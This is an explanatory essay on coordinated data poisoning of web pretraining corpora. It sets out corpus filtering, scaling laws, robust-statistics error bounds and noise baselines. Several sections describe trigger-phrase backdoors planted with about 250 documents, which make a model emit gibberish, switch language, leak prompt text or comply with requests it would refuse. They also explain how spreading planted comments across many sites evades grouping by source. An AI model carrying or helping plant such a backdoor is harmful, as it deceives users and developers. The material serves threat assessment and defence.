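# How Much Coordinated Poisoning Matters in an Already Noisy Web Corpus

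## What is being compared, and the terms needed

Data poisoning means planting examples in a model's training data so that the model learns something its developers did not intend. Language models are vulnerable because most of their training text comes from the public web, where anyone can publish. The web also contains a lot of junk text that nobody wrote to influence a model. In *Do we really have to filter out random noise in pre-training data*, Ru, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on data that was one-fifth random tokens, and the loss (a measure of prediction error) rose by only about 1%. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted 250 documents, which made up 0.00016% of their largest model's training tokens, and that model then produced gibberish whenever a chosen phrase appeared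 in its prompt.

These numbers are compatible because the 1% is an average over ordinary text, while the gibberish appears only after a phrase that ordinary text almost never contains. So anyone judging how much harm a coordinated campaign adds to the existing noise first has to specify the kind of harm and the text on which to measure it.

### How a web corpus is made

The usual raw material is Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that adds a new crawl about once a month. According to Common Crawl's *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), that month's crawl holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, and only 0.7 billion of the addresses were new. About two-thirds of the pages were repeat visits (own calculation). Developers combine many crawls, so their starting data is enormous and very repetitive.

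Olmo 3, a family of open models led by the Allen Institute for AI, is a convenient example because its developers published each step. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) pooled 104 crawls and cut them down as follows.

| Step | What it removes | Web documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Crawl and text extraction | Page code, leaving plain text | 252.6 billion |
| Rule-based filtering | Blocklisted spam and adult sites, pages of the wrong length, symbol soup, heavy repetition, non-English text | 38.8 billion |
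| Exact deduplication | Identical copies | 12.8 billion |
| Fuzzy deduplication | Near-identical copies | 9.8 billion |
| Substring deduplication | Long passages repeated across or within pages | 9.7 billion |
| Quality selection and mixing | Low-scoring pages and surplus text on some topics | 3.15 billion |

The last row involves several steps. A classifier scores each page by its resemblance to examples of good text, many of them from collections of questions and answers, and the developers sort the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands. They then drop the worst bands and repeat the best ones, up to seven times. So the number of planted pages on the web, the number in the corpus and the number of times training passes over them are three separate quantities. Deduplication reduces multiple copies of a page to one, but that copy can then be repeated in training if it scores well.

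Other corpora use much the same steps in a different order. *CuraWeb* (2026) describes a corpus built from crawls between 2013 and 2024, in which an early exact deduplication step reduced 184.9 billion documents to 41.4 billion. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a model trained on 20.7 trillion tokens, whose data pipeline adds a blocklist of known malicious domains and a classifier for prohibited content. The blocklist and classifier come closest to checking who wrote a page and why. Nearly everything else in the three pipelines targets low quality rather than hostile purpose.

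### What training does with the text

Software splits the surviving text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training procedure compares those probabilities with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's internal numbers, its parameters, to make that token likelier. In symbols, for preceding text $x$ and actual next token $w$, the loss is

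$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log p(w \mid x)\right],$$

where $p$ is the model's probability and the average runs over the data. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 after "The capital of France is", that token costs about 0.1. At a probability of 0.01 it costs 4.6.

This formula has no term for truth or intent, so a planted sentence counts as much as an honest one of the same length. But the formula does condition on $x$, so a document mainly affects predictions in contexts that resemble its own. For example, a million pages of garbled shop listings have little effect on what a model predicts after "The capital of France is".

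### Why larger models train on more text

Whether a fixed amount of poison gets diluted depends on how fast the clean text grows. The standard reference here is Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models to find the best way to spend a fixed computing budget. They fitted the final loss as a function of the number of parameters $N$ and the number of training tokens $D$:

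$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}.$$

$E$ is the loss that would remain even for an ideal predictor, since text is not fully predictable. The second term is the penalty for a model of limited size and the third is the penalty for limited data. Training costs about $6ND$ operations, so a larger model leaves room for fewer tokens. Minimising the loss under that constraint gives

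$$N_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} \propto C^{\alpha/(\alpha+\beta)},$$

where $C$ is the computing budget. If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are nearly equal, both exponents are close to one half, and a developer who doubles the model should also double the text. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponents in three ways and got 0.50 and 0.50, 0.49 and 0.51, and 0.46 and 0.54. They then tested the prediction with a model called Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. It beat the four times larger Gopher, trained with the same computing budget on about 300 billion tokens.

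Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became the rule of thumb, and people now call a training set of that size "Chinchilla-optimal". *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that with $\alpha \approx \beta \approx 0.35$, a 20-to-1 ratio requires $B \approx 2.85A$. When the exponents are equal, the best ratio is $(B/A)^{1/\alpha}$, and $2.85^{1/0.35}$ is about 20 (own calculation).

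Souly and colleagues used this recipe in their main experiments, so their 600-million-parameter model trained on about 12 billion tokens and their 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion. Commercial practice has since moved far from it. A developer who expects heavy use will train a small model for much longer, because a small model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3. The larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion parameters and trained on 5.5 trillion tokens in its main pretraining stage, or about 170 tokens per parameter (own calculation). The amount of clean text can therefore grow a hundredfold with no change in model size, so an assessor shouldn't infer the size of a corpus from the size of a model.

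### Noise, poison, share and count

Ordinary noise is low-quality text with no common aim. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025) lists examples such as boilerplate, navigation menus, advertisements, duplicates and pages generated from a template. Ru and colleagues add garbled text, which comes from decoding errors, sites that scramble their content to keep crawlers away, and sites that nobody maintains. Mistakes, such as a wrong date on a hobbyist's history page, are also ordinary noise.

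In coordinated poisoning, one party plants documents that together are meant to teach a model a chosen behaviour or claim. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a campaign that leaves comments favouring one company over its rival under articles on many unrelated sites. The party behind the campaign owns none of the sites and cannot know which pages a crawler will collect.

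The line between noise and poisoning is not perfectly sharp. Spammers also have aims, and a large enough network of pages praising one brand of vitamins would meet the definition of poisoning even if its owner was only trying to influence search engines. Spam as a whole counts as noise because thousands of spammers are promoting thousands of different things. Malice is neither necessary nor sufficient for poisoning; the test is whether the documents would train a model toward the same result.

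The poison share, written ε, is the fraction of the training data that comes from the campaign. It can be measured in documents or in tokens, and the two shares may differ a lot. They differ even for harmless sources such as Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks, which together make up 0.067% of the documents in the Olmo 3 data pool but about 0.04% of the tokens (own calculation from the published totals). The gap can be far wider for comments. The planted comments that Graf and colleagues simulated averaged 37.5 words, so a long article with one such comment counts as a whole poisoned document, although the attacker wrote perhaps a few per cent of it.

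The poison count is the absolute number of poisoned documents or tokens, regardless of corpus size. Souly and colleagues used 250 poisoned documents averaging 1,680 tokens each, or 420,000 tokens in total. Those tokens make up 0.0035% of a 12-billion-token corpus and 0.00016% of a 260-billion-token one. They would make up about 0.000002% of a corpus the size of JoyAI-LLM Flash's (own calculation).

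If the poisoned share of the corpus is held fixed instead of the number of documents, the attacker must supply more documents as the corpus grows. *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs* (2024) studied an adversary who controls 0.1% of the pretraining data. That would take about 155,000 documents of the same average length in the 260-billion-token corpus, and some 12 million in a corpus of 20.7 trillion tokens (own calculation). Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the 250-document study, objects to percentages because they imply volumes of poison that would probably never exist. Whether success depends on the number of poisoned documents or their share of the corpus is an empirical question, and the answer can change a threat assessment by orders of magnitude.

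### Triggers, backdoors and post-training

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. In its taxonomy of attacks, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) traces backdoors to image classifiers in 2017, where a small patch in the corner of a picture could serve as the trigger, and mentions later work that used a pair of sunglasses as the trigger for face recognition. In a language model, the trigger is typically a phrase. One backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied makes a model switch from English to German after the trigger phrase.

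The attack success rate is the fraction of triggered prompts on which the planted behaviour appears. If 100 prompts carry the trigger and 90 of the continuations come out in German, the rate is 90%. The rate alone is a poor measure of precision, since a model that always wrote German would score 100%. Souly and colleagues therefore also report how often the model stays in English when the prompt has no trigger and when it has a phrase that only looks like the trigger. For the gibberish backdoor, they instead measured perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token and is high for random text. They count a rise of more than 50 as a successful attack. A perplexity rise and a success rate are not interchangeable, so comparing experiments requires knowing which one each result uses.

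All of this can be measured at different stages of a model's training. Pretraining produces what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a base model, which continues text but is not yet an assistant. Post-training turns it into one. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers in which one is better, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that pass some test, such as correct solutions to maths problems. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 47 days of pretraining and related stages, then about nine days of post-training.

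Users normally use only the finished assistant, so a backdoor in a base model suggests that the assistant may have one too, but doesn't show that it does. Poison can also enter during post-training without coming from the web, for example through contractors who write the fine-tuning examples.

### Three kinds of harm

Poisoning can worsen a model's average performance, as ordinary noise does, so that the model predicts slightly less well and makes a few more errors across its inputs. NIST calls deliberate attempts to do this availability poisoning. Early cases include attacks on spam filters, in which junk mail stuffed with the vocabulary of legitimate mail trained the filter to block real messages. The effects of noise and poison can both be measured here by loss or test accuracy. Developers also have a fair chance of noticing the harm, since their standard metrics track average performance.

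A changed answer on an ordinary subject barely changes the average. Graf and colleagues test whether a model now favours Boeing over Airbus, or one vaccine maker over another. Such a shift needs no trigger, and everyone who asks about the subject is exposed to it. But honest people also write about aircraft makers, so the planted text competes with theirs and is most naturally compared with other documents on that subject rather than the whole corpus. NIST's closest category is targeted poisoning, which changes a model's output on a small set of chosen inputs. The fit is loose because most of the attacks NIST lists there were built for image classifiers.

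That competition mostly disappears when the behaviour appears only after a trigger. Honest authors have no reason to write the trigger phrase, and spammers rarely write it either, so little other text teaches the model anything different about it. After the trigger, the model may produce gibberish, comply with requests it would otherwise refuse, or, in an example from *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, repeat confidential text from earlier in the prompt. Ordinary evaluations can miss all of these behaviours because their prompts don't contain the trigger.

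The gibberish backdoor makes a model produce gibberish only when a trigger appears in its input, so the model may score normally on every standard test. Researchers call this a "denial-of-service" attack, a term that can wrongly suggest damage to the whole model.

An assessor first names the harm. For average performance, the assessor then chooses a statistical model of the contamination, calculates the most damage a given share could do, and compares that with the measured damage from the noise already present. For the other two harms, the assessor estimates how much honest text shares the context in question and decides whether the poison count or the poison share better predicts the harm. The assessor then estimates how much planted text would reach the corpus and how much of its effect would remain after post-training. The last step is to compare the planted text with a control that has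 the same amount of text in the same places but no common aim.

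## Choose a contamination model and bound the harm to average behaviour

Robust statistics, which deals with partly wrong data, offers several models of contamination. They differ in what a corrupting party can do to the data and how much that party knows. For each model, statisticians have worked out how accurate an estimate can be when a share ε of the data is bad. These limits assume the worst possible bad data, so they are usually too pessimistic for ordinary noise and closer to the truth for a well-designed campaign.

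### Adding pages and replacing pages

The standard model goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964. Let $P$ be the distribution of clean documents. Under Huber contamination, every document in the corpus comes independently from the mixture

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q,$$

where $Q$ can be any distribution at all. This fits someone who posts new pages, because posting leaves the honest pages as they were and only adds to what a crawler can find. $Q$ might be junk on thousands of subjects, or it might be a few hundred documents with a single aim. The model treats both in the same way, so whatever coordination adds has to come from the shape of $Q$ and not from the size of ε.

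An assessor can't estimate ε from the corpus, because the bad documents might look just like good ones. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015) point out in *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* that ε can't be estimated while $Q$ is unspecified. The assessor has to get the figure from another source, such as a count of the pages that an attacker could publish and get past the filters.

Under Huber contamination the number of bad documents is itself random. In a corpus of 155 million documents with a poison share of 0.00016%, it would average about 250 and typically vary by 16 or so either way (own calculation). An attacker who plants exactly 250 documents fits a version with a fixed number of outliers better. In that version, a set $O$ of at most $\varepsilon n$ of the $n$ documents comes from $Q$ and the rest come from $P$:

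$$X_i \sim Q \ \text{ for } i \in O, \qquad X_i \sim P \ \text{ for } i \notin O, \qquad |O| \le \varepsilon n.$$

The choice between Huber contamination and a fixed number of outliers hardly matters. Bateni and Dalalyan (2019), in *Confidence regions and minimax rates in outlier-robust estimation on the probability simplex*, show that the worst-case error under Huber contamination is at most the worst-case error with a fixed number of outliers at twice the share, plus a remainder proportional to $e^{-n\varepsilon/3}$. With 250 expected outliers, that factor is about $10^{-36}$ (own calculation). They also define a broader model that naturally describes a planned campaign, because the attacker writes the bad documents jointly and can make one page complement another.

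The most powerful attacker in this literature reads the sample first. Clean documents $Y_1,\dots,Y_n$ come from $P$, and the attacker looks at all of them and then changes up to $\varepsilon n$ of them in any way:

$$Y_1,\dots,Y_n \sim P, \qquad \#\{i : X_i \neq Y_i\} \le \varepsilon n.$$

Statisticians call this strong contamination, and learning theorists call it nasty noise. An attacker can replace documents by editing existing pages, for example by rewriting an encyclopedia article or buying an abandoned site and changing its contents. Each edit adds bad text and removes honest text of the attacker's choosing. Reading the whole sample first is much harder, and would take something like an insider with access to the finished corpus.

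*On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (Blanc, Lange and colleagues, 2022) treats adding, removing and replacing data as separate powers. An attacker who can only add data must add 10,000 documents to 990,000 clean ones to control 1% of the corpus. Removal alone also happens on the web, for example when a site blocks crawlers or takes pages down after a complaint.

When a campaign leaves a comment under somebody else's article, which Graf and colleagues call third-party content injection, an assessor who counts documents sees a replaced document, since the page is no longer the one its author published, while an assessor who counts tokens sees only an addition. The assessor therefore has to choose the unit of counting before choosing a contamination model.

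Curation can also cause planted pages to replace other pages instead of only adding to them. A developer who wants a corpus of fixed size will drop another page for every planted page that gets in. If the dropped pages are chosen at random, the clean part of the corpus still follows $P$ and Huber's model holds. But a developer who limits the amount of text on each subject may drop clean pages on the campaign's subject, in which case the campaign has removed text as well as added it.

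### Blind noise, and the two meanings of "oblivious"

Blind noise comes from the theory of regression, where the task is to predict a response $y$ from a list of features $x$. The noise is blind if it ignores the features:

$$y_i = x_i^\top \beta + z_i, \qquad z_i \sim (1-\varepsilon)\,N(0,\sigma^2) + \varepsilon Q, \qquad z_i \ \text{independent of}\ x_i.$$

In a language model, the features correspond to the preceding text and the response to the next token. A decoding fault that garbles one character in fifty, regardless of what the page is about, is close to blind noise. Most junk on the web comes with its own preceding text, so Huber contamination describes it better than blind noise does.

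The regression literature calls blind noise "oblivious", which is confusing because the word has another meaning. For Bateni and Dalalyan, and for Blanc and colleagues, an oblivious attacker commits to the corruption before the sample is drawn. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for noise that doesn't depend on the features, and calls noise that does "adaptive", even if whoever adds it has never seen the data.

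An attacker is sometimes called oblivious for acting before the sample exists, but in regression, oblivious noise is noise that ignores content. Somebody who posts comments against an aircraft maker under articles about that maker is oblivious only in the first sense, because the comments depend heavily on the content around them. An assessor who confuses the two meanings could apply a reassuring theorem about the second kind to a campaign it doesn't cover. It is safer to call the attacker "sample-oblivious" and the noise "blind".

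### Hiding the corpus gives little protection

Attackers on the public web are nearly always sample-oblivious, because they publish before the crawl and don't know which pages will survive filtering. This ignorance may not limit the damage.

For some calculations, it matters whether an attacker sees the data before tampering with it. Blanc and colleagues give the example of an analyst who flips a fair coin many times and reports whether the number of heads is a multiple of 100. An attacker who can only bias the coin slightly beforehand barely changes the chance of a "yes", but one who sees the flips and can alter a small share of them can decide the answer. They also study a remedy, which is to collect many more flips than the calculation needs and use a random subset. Seeing the flips then helps the attacker much less, because the attacker has to tamper with the large collection without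 knowing which flips the subset will contain.

In work first posted in 2021, Blanc and colleagues proved that the two kinds of attacker are equivalent in two cases. The first is an algorithm that uses the data only through averages, known as a statistical-query algorithm, which behaves about the same against both attackers without any subsampling. The other is an attacker who can only add data. There the equivalence holds for every algorithm, provided that the analyst subsamples from a larger collection. Blanc and Valiant (2026), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, whose general result dates from 2024, extended this to every type of corruption, including removal and replacement. If an algorithm uses $n$ samples, it is enough to collect

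$$m = O\!\left(\frac{n^4 (\ln d)^2}{\delta^4}\right)$$

samples and run the algorithm on a random $n$ of them. Here $d$ is the number of different values to which the attacker could change a sample, and $\delta$ is the largest difference in behaviour that the analyst will accept.

This recipe can't be followed literally for a web corpus, because $n^4$ is already $10^{24}$ for a million samples. But some increase in sample size is unavoidable. *The Full Landscape of Robust Mean Testing* (2023) compares the two attackers on testing the mean of a normal distribution. By Blanc and Valiant's account of that result, a problem that takes $n$ samples against the sample-oblivious attacker takes roughly $n^{4/3}$ against one who sees the data, even if both can only add points. The gap seems to disappear for algorithms that run in reasonable time.

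There are also problems where no amount of data offsets the advantage an attacker gains from seeing the sample. Lechner, Bie and Kamath (2025), in *On the Learnability of Distribution Classes with Adaptive Adversaries*, construct a family of distributions that a learner can estimate when an attacker adds data without seeing the sample, but not when the attacker sees it first. This doesn't contradict the equivalence theorem, because the sample size in the theorem grows with the logarithm of the number of possible values, and their construction needs infinitely many. They call their problem somewhat contrived. Documents have finite length and use a finite vocabulary, so the exception doesn't apply directly to text. The logarithm is still large, at about 23,000 for documents of 2,000 tokens with 100,000 possible tokens (own calculation).

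For average behaviour, a developer shouldn't count on keeping the crawl secret. An attacker who can't see the final corpus can still impose the same kind of error floor as one who can, although the amount of data the developer needs to reach that floor differs. Blanc and Valiant likewise conclude that private data isn't much more robust than public data. But their guarantee applies to uniform random subsampling, and quality filters don't select uniformly. Subsampling also removes only the attacker's advantage from having seen the data, since on average it leaves the share of poisoned data unchanged.

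### Where the error floor comes from

The argument for a floor on the error needs only two possible truths that the attacker can make look the same. *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches* (Jain and Orlitsky, 2019) gives a very simple version. In terms of text, suppose that in honest writing a certain word either never follows a certain phrase or follows it in a share ε of cases. If the word never follows the phrase, an attacker who controls a share ε of the data can add it until it appears in a share ε of cases. If it already follows the phrase that often, the attacker can imitate honest writing. The data look the same either way, so any estimate of the word's frequency is wrong by at least ε/2 under one of the two possibilities, however much data there is.

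The same thing works for a normal distribution. Take two of them, $P_1$ and $P_2$, each with variance 1 and with means that differ by $\delta$. If the clean data follow $P_1$, the attacker adds data where $P_2$ is higher, and if they follow $P_2$, the attacker adds data where $P_1$ is higher. In both cases the corpus ends up with a distribution proportional to $\max(P_1,P_2)$. The attacker has just enough bad data to do this when

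$$\mathrm{TV}(P_1,P_2) = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon},$$

where TV is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. For nearby normal distributions it is about $0.4\,\delta$. The attacker can therefore hide a difference of about $2.5\,\varepsilon$, and any estimate of the mean must be off by about $1.25\,\varepsilon$ in one of the cases (own calculation).

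On top of this comes the ordinary sampling error. If the mean has $p$ coordinates and each is an average over $n$ clean samples, the expected squared error is $p/n$. Chen, Gao and Ren (2017), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, prove that under Huber contamination the best achievable squared error is, up to constant factors,

$$\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \asymp \max\!\left(\frac{p}{n},\ \varepsilon^2\right).$$

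No method beats this rate, and Tukey's median achieves it when ε is below one fifth. Tukey's median is the deepest point in the data, meaning that every half-space containing it also contains many data points. Computing it is slow when there are many coordinates.

Methods that need less computation can do much worse. A single extreme outlier can move the ordinary average arbitrarily far. Taking the median of each coordinate separately is safer, but its squared error is of order $p\max(1/n,\varepsilon^2)$, so the error that remains however large the sample is $p$ times higher than for Tukey's median. With 100 coordinates and 1% contamination, that remaining error is of order 0.01, compared with 0.0001 for Tukey's median.

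Extra data stops helping at about $n = p/\varepsilon^2$, when $p/n$ has fallen to $\varepsilon^2$. The table gives this threshold for $p = 100$ (own calculation, ignoring constant factors).

| Poison share ε | Floor on the squared error | Sample size at which extra data stops helping | Bad samples at that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.01 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 0.0001 | 1 million | 10,000 |
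| 0.1% | 0.000001 | 100 million | 100,000 |
| 0.00016% | about $2.6\times10^{-12}$ | about $4\times10^{13}$ | about 60 million |

The 250 documents in the largest experiment by Souly and colleagues make up the smallest share in the table. At that share, contamination would start to limit the estimate only after 40 trillion samples, about twice the number of tokens in JoyAI-LLM Flash's training data. The estimate keeps its clean rate with up to about $\sqrt{np}$ outliers. For $n$ = 155 million documents and $p$ = 100 coordinates, that is roughly 124,000 bad documents (own calculation), so 250 would be far too few to affect the estimate noticeably.

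A language model's parameters aren't the coordinates of a normal mean, so setting $p$ to the parameter count wouldn't give a forecast for any real model. It would push the crossover out much further, because a larger $p$ raises the sampling error and leaves the floor unchanged. Only the general pattern carries over to language models. Contamination matters only after the error from limited data has become smaller than the error from bad data, and this happens much sooner for things that are easy to learn.

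### From estimation error to a language model's loss

Language models estimate how often tokens follow one another, so the theory for frequencies is a closer match than the theory for normal means. Bateni and Dalalyan study an unknown distribution with $s$ possible outcomes and find that the best achievable total variation error is of order

$$\sqrt{s/n} + \varepsilon.$$

Plain counting attains this rate, even against an attacker who sees the data. Averaging works here, although it fails for normal means, because each observation adds at most one to a count. No other way of fitting the same counts can improve on the rate, so a developer who wants to do better needs other information about which documents are bad, such as who published them.

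There is a simple link to the loss that developers track. Suppose an ideal model trained on unlimited contaminated data and learned the mixture $P_\varepsilon$ exactly. It would reserve a share ε of its probability for bad documents, so it would give each honest document at least $1-\varepsilon$ times the probability that a clean model gives it. The average loss on honest text would therefore rise by at most

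$$-\log(1-\varepsilon) \approx \varepsilon$$

At 1% contamination, the bound on the harm is 0.01 (own calculation). If whole documents are either good or bad, that bound covers an entire document rather than each token, because the ideal model soon identifies the kind of document from its opening words. Noise scattered inside good documents can do this much harm at every token, because the earlier text doesn't show where the next error will be.

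Real models have limited size and limited training, and measurements of them look less tidy. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training data was poisoned. The poison was random and carried no backdoor, and they used larger shares than backdoor studies do. They then measured the relative rise in perplexity on clean text, and it roughly followed a power law,

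$$\Delta(\varepsilon) \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

with an exponent $a$ that wasn't a whole number. Both $C$ and $a$ drifted during training and changed with model size.

This is surprising because a smooth theory gives $a = 2$. A well-trained model is at a minimum of the loss, where the slope is zero. A little poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to ε, so the loss on clean text rises only in proportion to ε². Halder and colleagues prove that no smooth model of this kind, starting from the clean optimum, can produce a fractional exponent.

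Their explanation relies on rare but informative examples. Ignoring extreme examples loses some signal, but using them gives poison more influence, and the best compromise depends on ε. In a simplified regression where $q$ describes how rare the extremes are, the exponent is $q/(q+2)$ if the number of samples grows in proportion to the number of dimensions, and $2-2/q$ if data is plentiful. With $q = 4$, these are 0.67 and 1.5. They offer this only as a hypothesis for language models, supported by some numerical evidence.

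The exponent matters when extrapolating from one share of poison to another. If 1% poison raises perplexity by some amount, the rise at 0.01% would be one ten-thousandth as large with an exponent of 2, but almost one twentieth as large with an exponent of 0.67 (own calculation). An exponent below 1 can't hold for an ideal model at very small shares, because the harm would exceed the bound of about ε. If one appears in practice, it reflects limited data or incomplete training, both of which are normal for real models. An assessor should therefore measure the harm at several shares and several stages of training before relying on a fitted curve.

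### When most of the data can be wrong

Under blind noise there need be no floor at all. d'Orsi, Novikov and Steurer (2020), in *Consistent regression when oblivious outliers overwhelm*, study regression with $d$ unknown coefficients and normally distributed features. Only a fraction α of the $n$ responses has noise of size at most 1, and the others can be off by any amount as long as the errors ignore the features. If

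$$n \ge C\,\frac{d}{\alpha^2}$$

for a large enough constant $C$, then with high probability the squared error is at most of order

$$\frac{d}{\alpha^2 n}.$$

This goes to zero as $n$ grows, even when most of the responses are junk, so more data can make up for blind noise. With 100 coefficients and 90% junk, the condition requires some multiple of 10,000 responses. A million responses give a squared error of order 0.01, about the same as 10,000 clean ones (own calculation, constants ignored).

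The method minimises Huber's loss, which squares small errors but counts large ones only in proportion to their size. The case of one coefficient shows why this works. Dividing each response by its feature gives $\beta + z_i/x_i$. The features are negative as often as positive, so an error of 1,000 chosen without seeing them raises this ratio about half the time and lowers it the other half. The median ratio therefore stays near $\beta$ even if nine responses in ten are wrong.

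An attacker who knows the features can give every error the same sign as its feature, so that every bad response pushes the ratio upwards. With normally distributed features and noise of variance 1, corrupting one response in ten this way moves the median by 0.18, however much data there is (own calculation). Aligned errors in 10% of responses therefore do lasting damage, while blind errors in 90% would not, which is the clearest case in the theory of coordination mattering more than volume.

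The result about blind noise extends beyond ordinary regression. *Consistent Estimation for PCA and Sparse Regression with Oblivious Outliers* (d'Orsi, Liu and colleagues, 2021) proves similar guarantees for regression where only $k$ of the $d$ coefficients are nonzero, using about $(k\log d)/\alpha^2$ samples. It also covers principal component analysis, which looks for a simple structure in a large table of numbers.

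Diakonikolas and colleagues examine an intermediate case, in which the features are clean but the bad responses can depend on them. Earlier work had claimed a floor proportional to ε here, and they found a mistake in its proof. The best possible error is in fact of order

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}} + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/p + e)}}\right),$$

which does go to zero, but extremely slowly. At 10% contamination and a million samples per coefficient, the second term has fallen from 0.1σ to about 0.03σ (own calculation). Their method also has to search through every direction in the data, which is infeasible in high dimensions, and they give strong evidence that no fast algorithm can get below a multiple of σε. For practical purposes the floor is still there.

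Probably little of this reassurance applies to language models. An attacker on the web writes the context as well as the continuation, so neither the blind nor the intermediate contamination model fits. Standard pretraining also has no equivalent of Huber's loss. It teaches the model to predict each continuation in proportion to how often it follows a given context. If 10% of next tokens are blind noise, a model with unlimited data will learn to give 10% of its probability to noise. Since blind noise spreads over many tokens, the right token usually remains the most likely, and a developer who always picks the most likely token may hardly notice the noise. If the errors are aligned, the model instead learns to give that 10% to a single wrong answer.

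### Grouping documents by source

So far every document has stood alone, but a corpus usually records which site each page came from. Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, show how much this can help. In their model every source supplies a batch of at least $k$ samples. A share ε of the sources is bad and can supply anything, even data chosen after looking at all the good batches. Every honest source follows a distribution within distance η of a common target. With enough batches, a learner can recover the target with an error of order

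$$\eta + \frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}.$$

They also prove that no method can do better than a constant multiple of this, even with infinitely many batches.

If all the honest sources follow the same distribution, so that η is zero, and 1% of sources are bad, then with 100 samples per source the floor is about 0.001, compared with about 0.01 for ungrouped data. The floor is lower because the learner can compare sources with one another. Suppose it is estimating how often a word appears. In an honest batch of $k$ samples, the word's frequency differs from the true one by roughly $1/\sqrt{k}$ through chance alone. The learner can identify and discard a bad source that departs much further than this. A bad source that stays within the normal range can distort its own batch by only about $1/\sqrt{k}$, so a share ε of such sources shifts the overall average by only about $\varepsilon/\sqrt{k}$.

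Qiao and Valiant's main algorithm takes exponential time and requires that fewer than one source in 900 be bad. Jain and Orlitsky found one that runs in polynomial time and proved that it works with up to 40% bad sources, though it loses a small logarithmic factor. They tested it in simulations with up to 49% bad sources. At one half the task becomes impossible, because a learner can't tell the honest half from the dishonest half.

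The theorem is most useful when honest sources are similar, but websites differ greatly from one another. A recipe site and a law blog, for example, don't share a distribution of words. If honest sources can be at a distance of $\eta = 0.05$ from the target, the error may be as large as 0.1 even with unlimited data and no attackers, because the lower bound includes a term of $2\eta$. Grouping is more promising for narrow comparisons, such as how often news sites make one particular claim, than for the text of the web as a whole.

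The other weak point is that ε is now a share of sources, and sources can be cheap. The theorem already allows the bad sources to coordinate as closely as they like, but it doesn't allow a large number of them. Suppose there are 10,000 sites with 100 documents each, and an attacker has 1,000 documents to place (the figures in this example are my own calculations). If the attacker puts them all on ten sites it owns, 0.1% of the sources are bad and the floor is about 0.0001. If the attacker instead places one document on each of 1,000 sites, a tenth of all sites are affected, but the frequency of a claim on each of them shifts by at most 0.01. Chance alone can produce differences of 0.05 between sites of this size, so comparing the sites doesn't reveal the attack, and the attacker keeps the full effect of a 0.1% share of the documents.

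The comment campaign that Graf and colleagues describe works in this way. An attacker who registers hundreds of domains gets a similar advantage, because software that groups pages by domain will count each one as a separate source. Grouping by owner would be better if the developer could identify the owners, but it wouldn't help with comments on legitimate sites. Those are better grouped by the person or account that wrote them, but text extraction normally discards that information.

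### What an average can hide

These limits are useful for judging harm spread across everything a model does. A poison share of 0.00016% can add only about 0.0000016 to an ideal model's loss on honest text. Real models are imperfect, but a campaign that small is still a poor way to make one worse in general. Lowering average quality would take a poison share large enough to be significant next to the junk already in the corpus.

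These bounds barely restrict where the error falls. A total variation error of ε can be spread thinly over all text or concentrated entirely in contexts that together make up a share ε of the text. A model could be completely wrong in those contexts without exceeding the bound. Behaviour after a trigger phrase is the extreme case, since it has hardly any weight in the average. Theories of targeted poisoning concern the error on one chosen input, where a few hundred documents may be most of the relevant data.

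## Measure what the existing noise already costs

A web corpus is contaminated before anyone attacks it, but developers still train useful models on it. The damage this contamination already does to a model is the baseline for judging a poisoning campaign's effect on average behaviour. Researchers usually measure that damage by adding junk to fairly clean text and checking how much worse the model gets, or by removing junk and checking how much it improves.

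### Random tokens

Ru and colleagues trained the smallest GPT-2 design, with 124 million parameters, on OpenWebText, which has about 8 billion tokens of web text. To imitate garbled pages, they drew random tokens from the whole vocabulary and made about 100 of them more frequent, because real garbage repeats some symbols. They added this noise at shares of 1%, 5% and 20% and treated the result as Huber contamination. They trained each model for 300,000 steps, which is roughly 200 billion tokens, or about 25 passes over the data (own calculation).

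The loss on clean text rose by about 0.2% with 5% noise and by about 1% with 20%. These figures overstate how much the noise itself interferes, because a model trained on 20% noise also trains on less clean text. The gap shrank when Ru and colleagues compared models after equal amounts of clean training. On text from arXiv and Wikipedia, the models trained with noise did better than the one trained without it, and nobody has really explained why.

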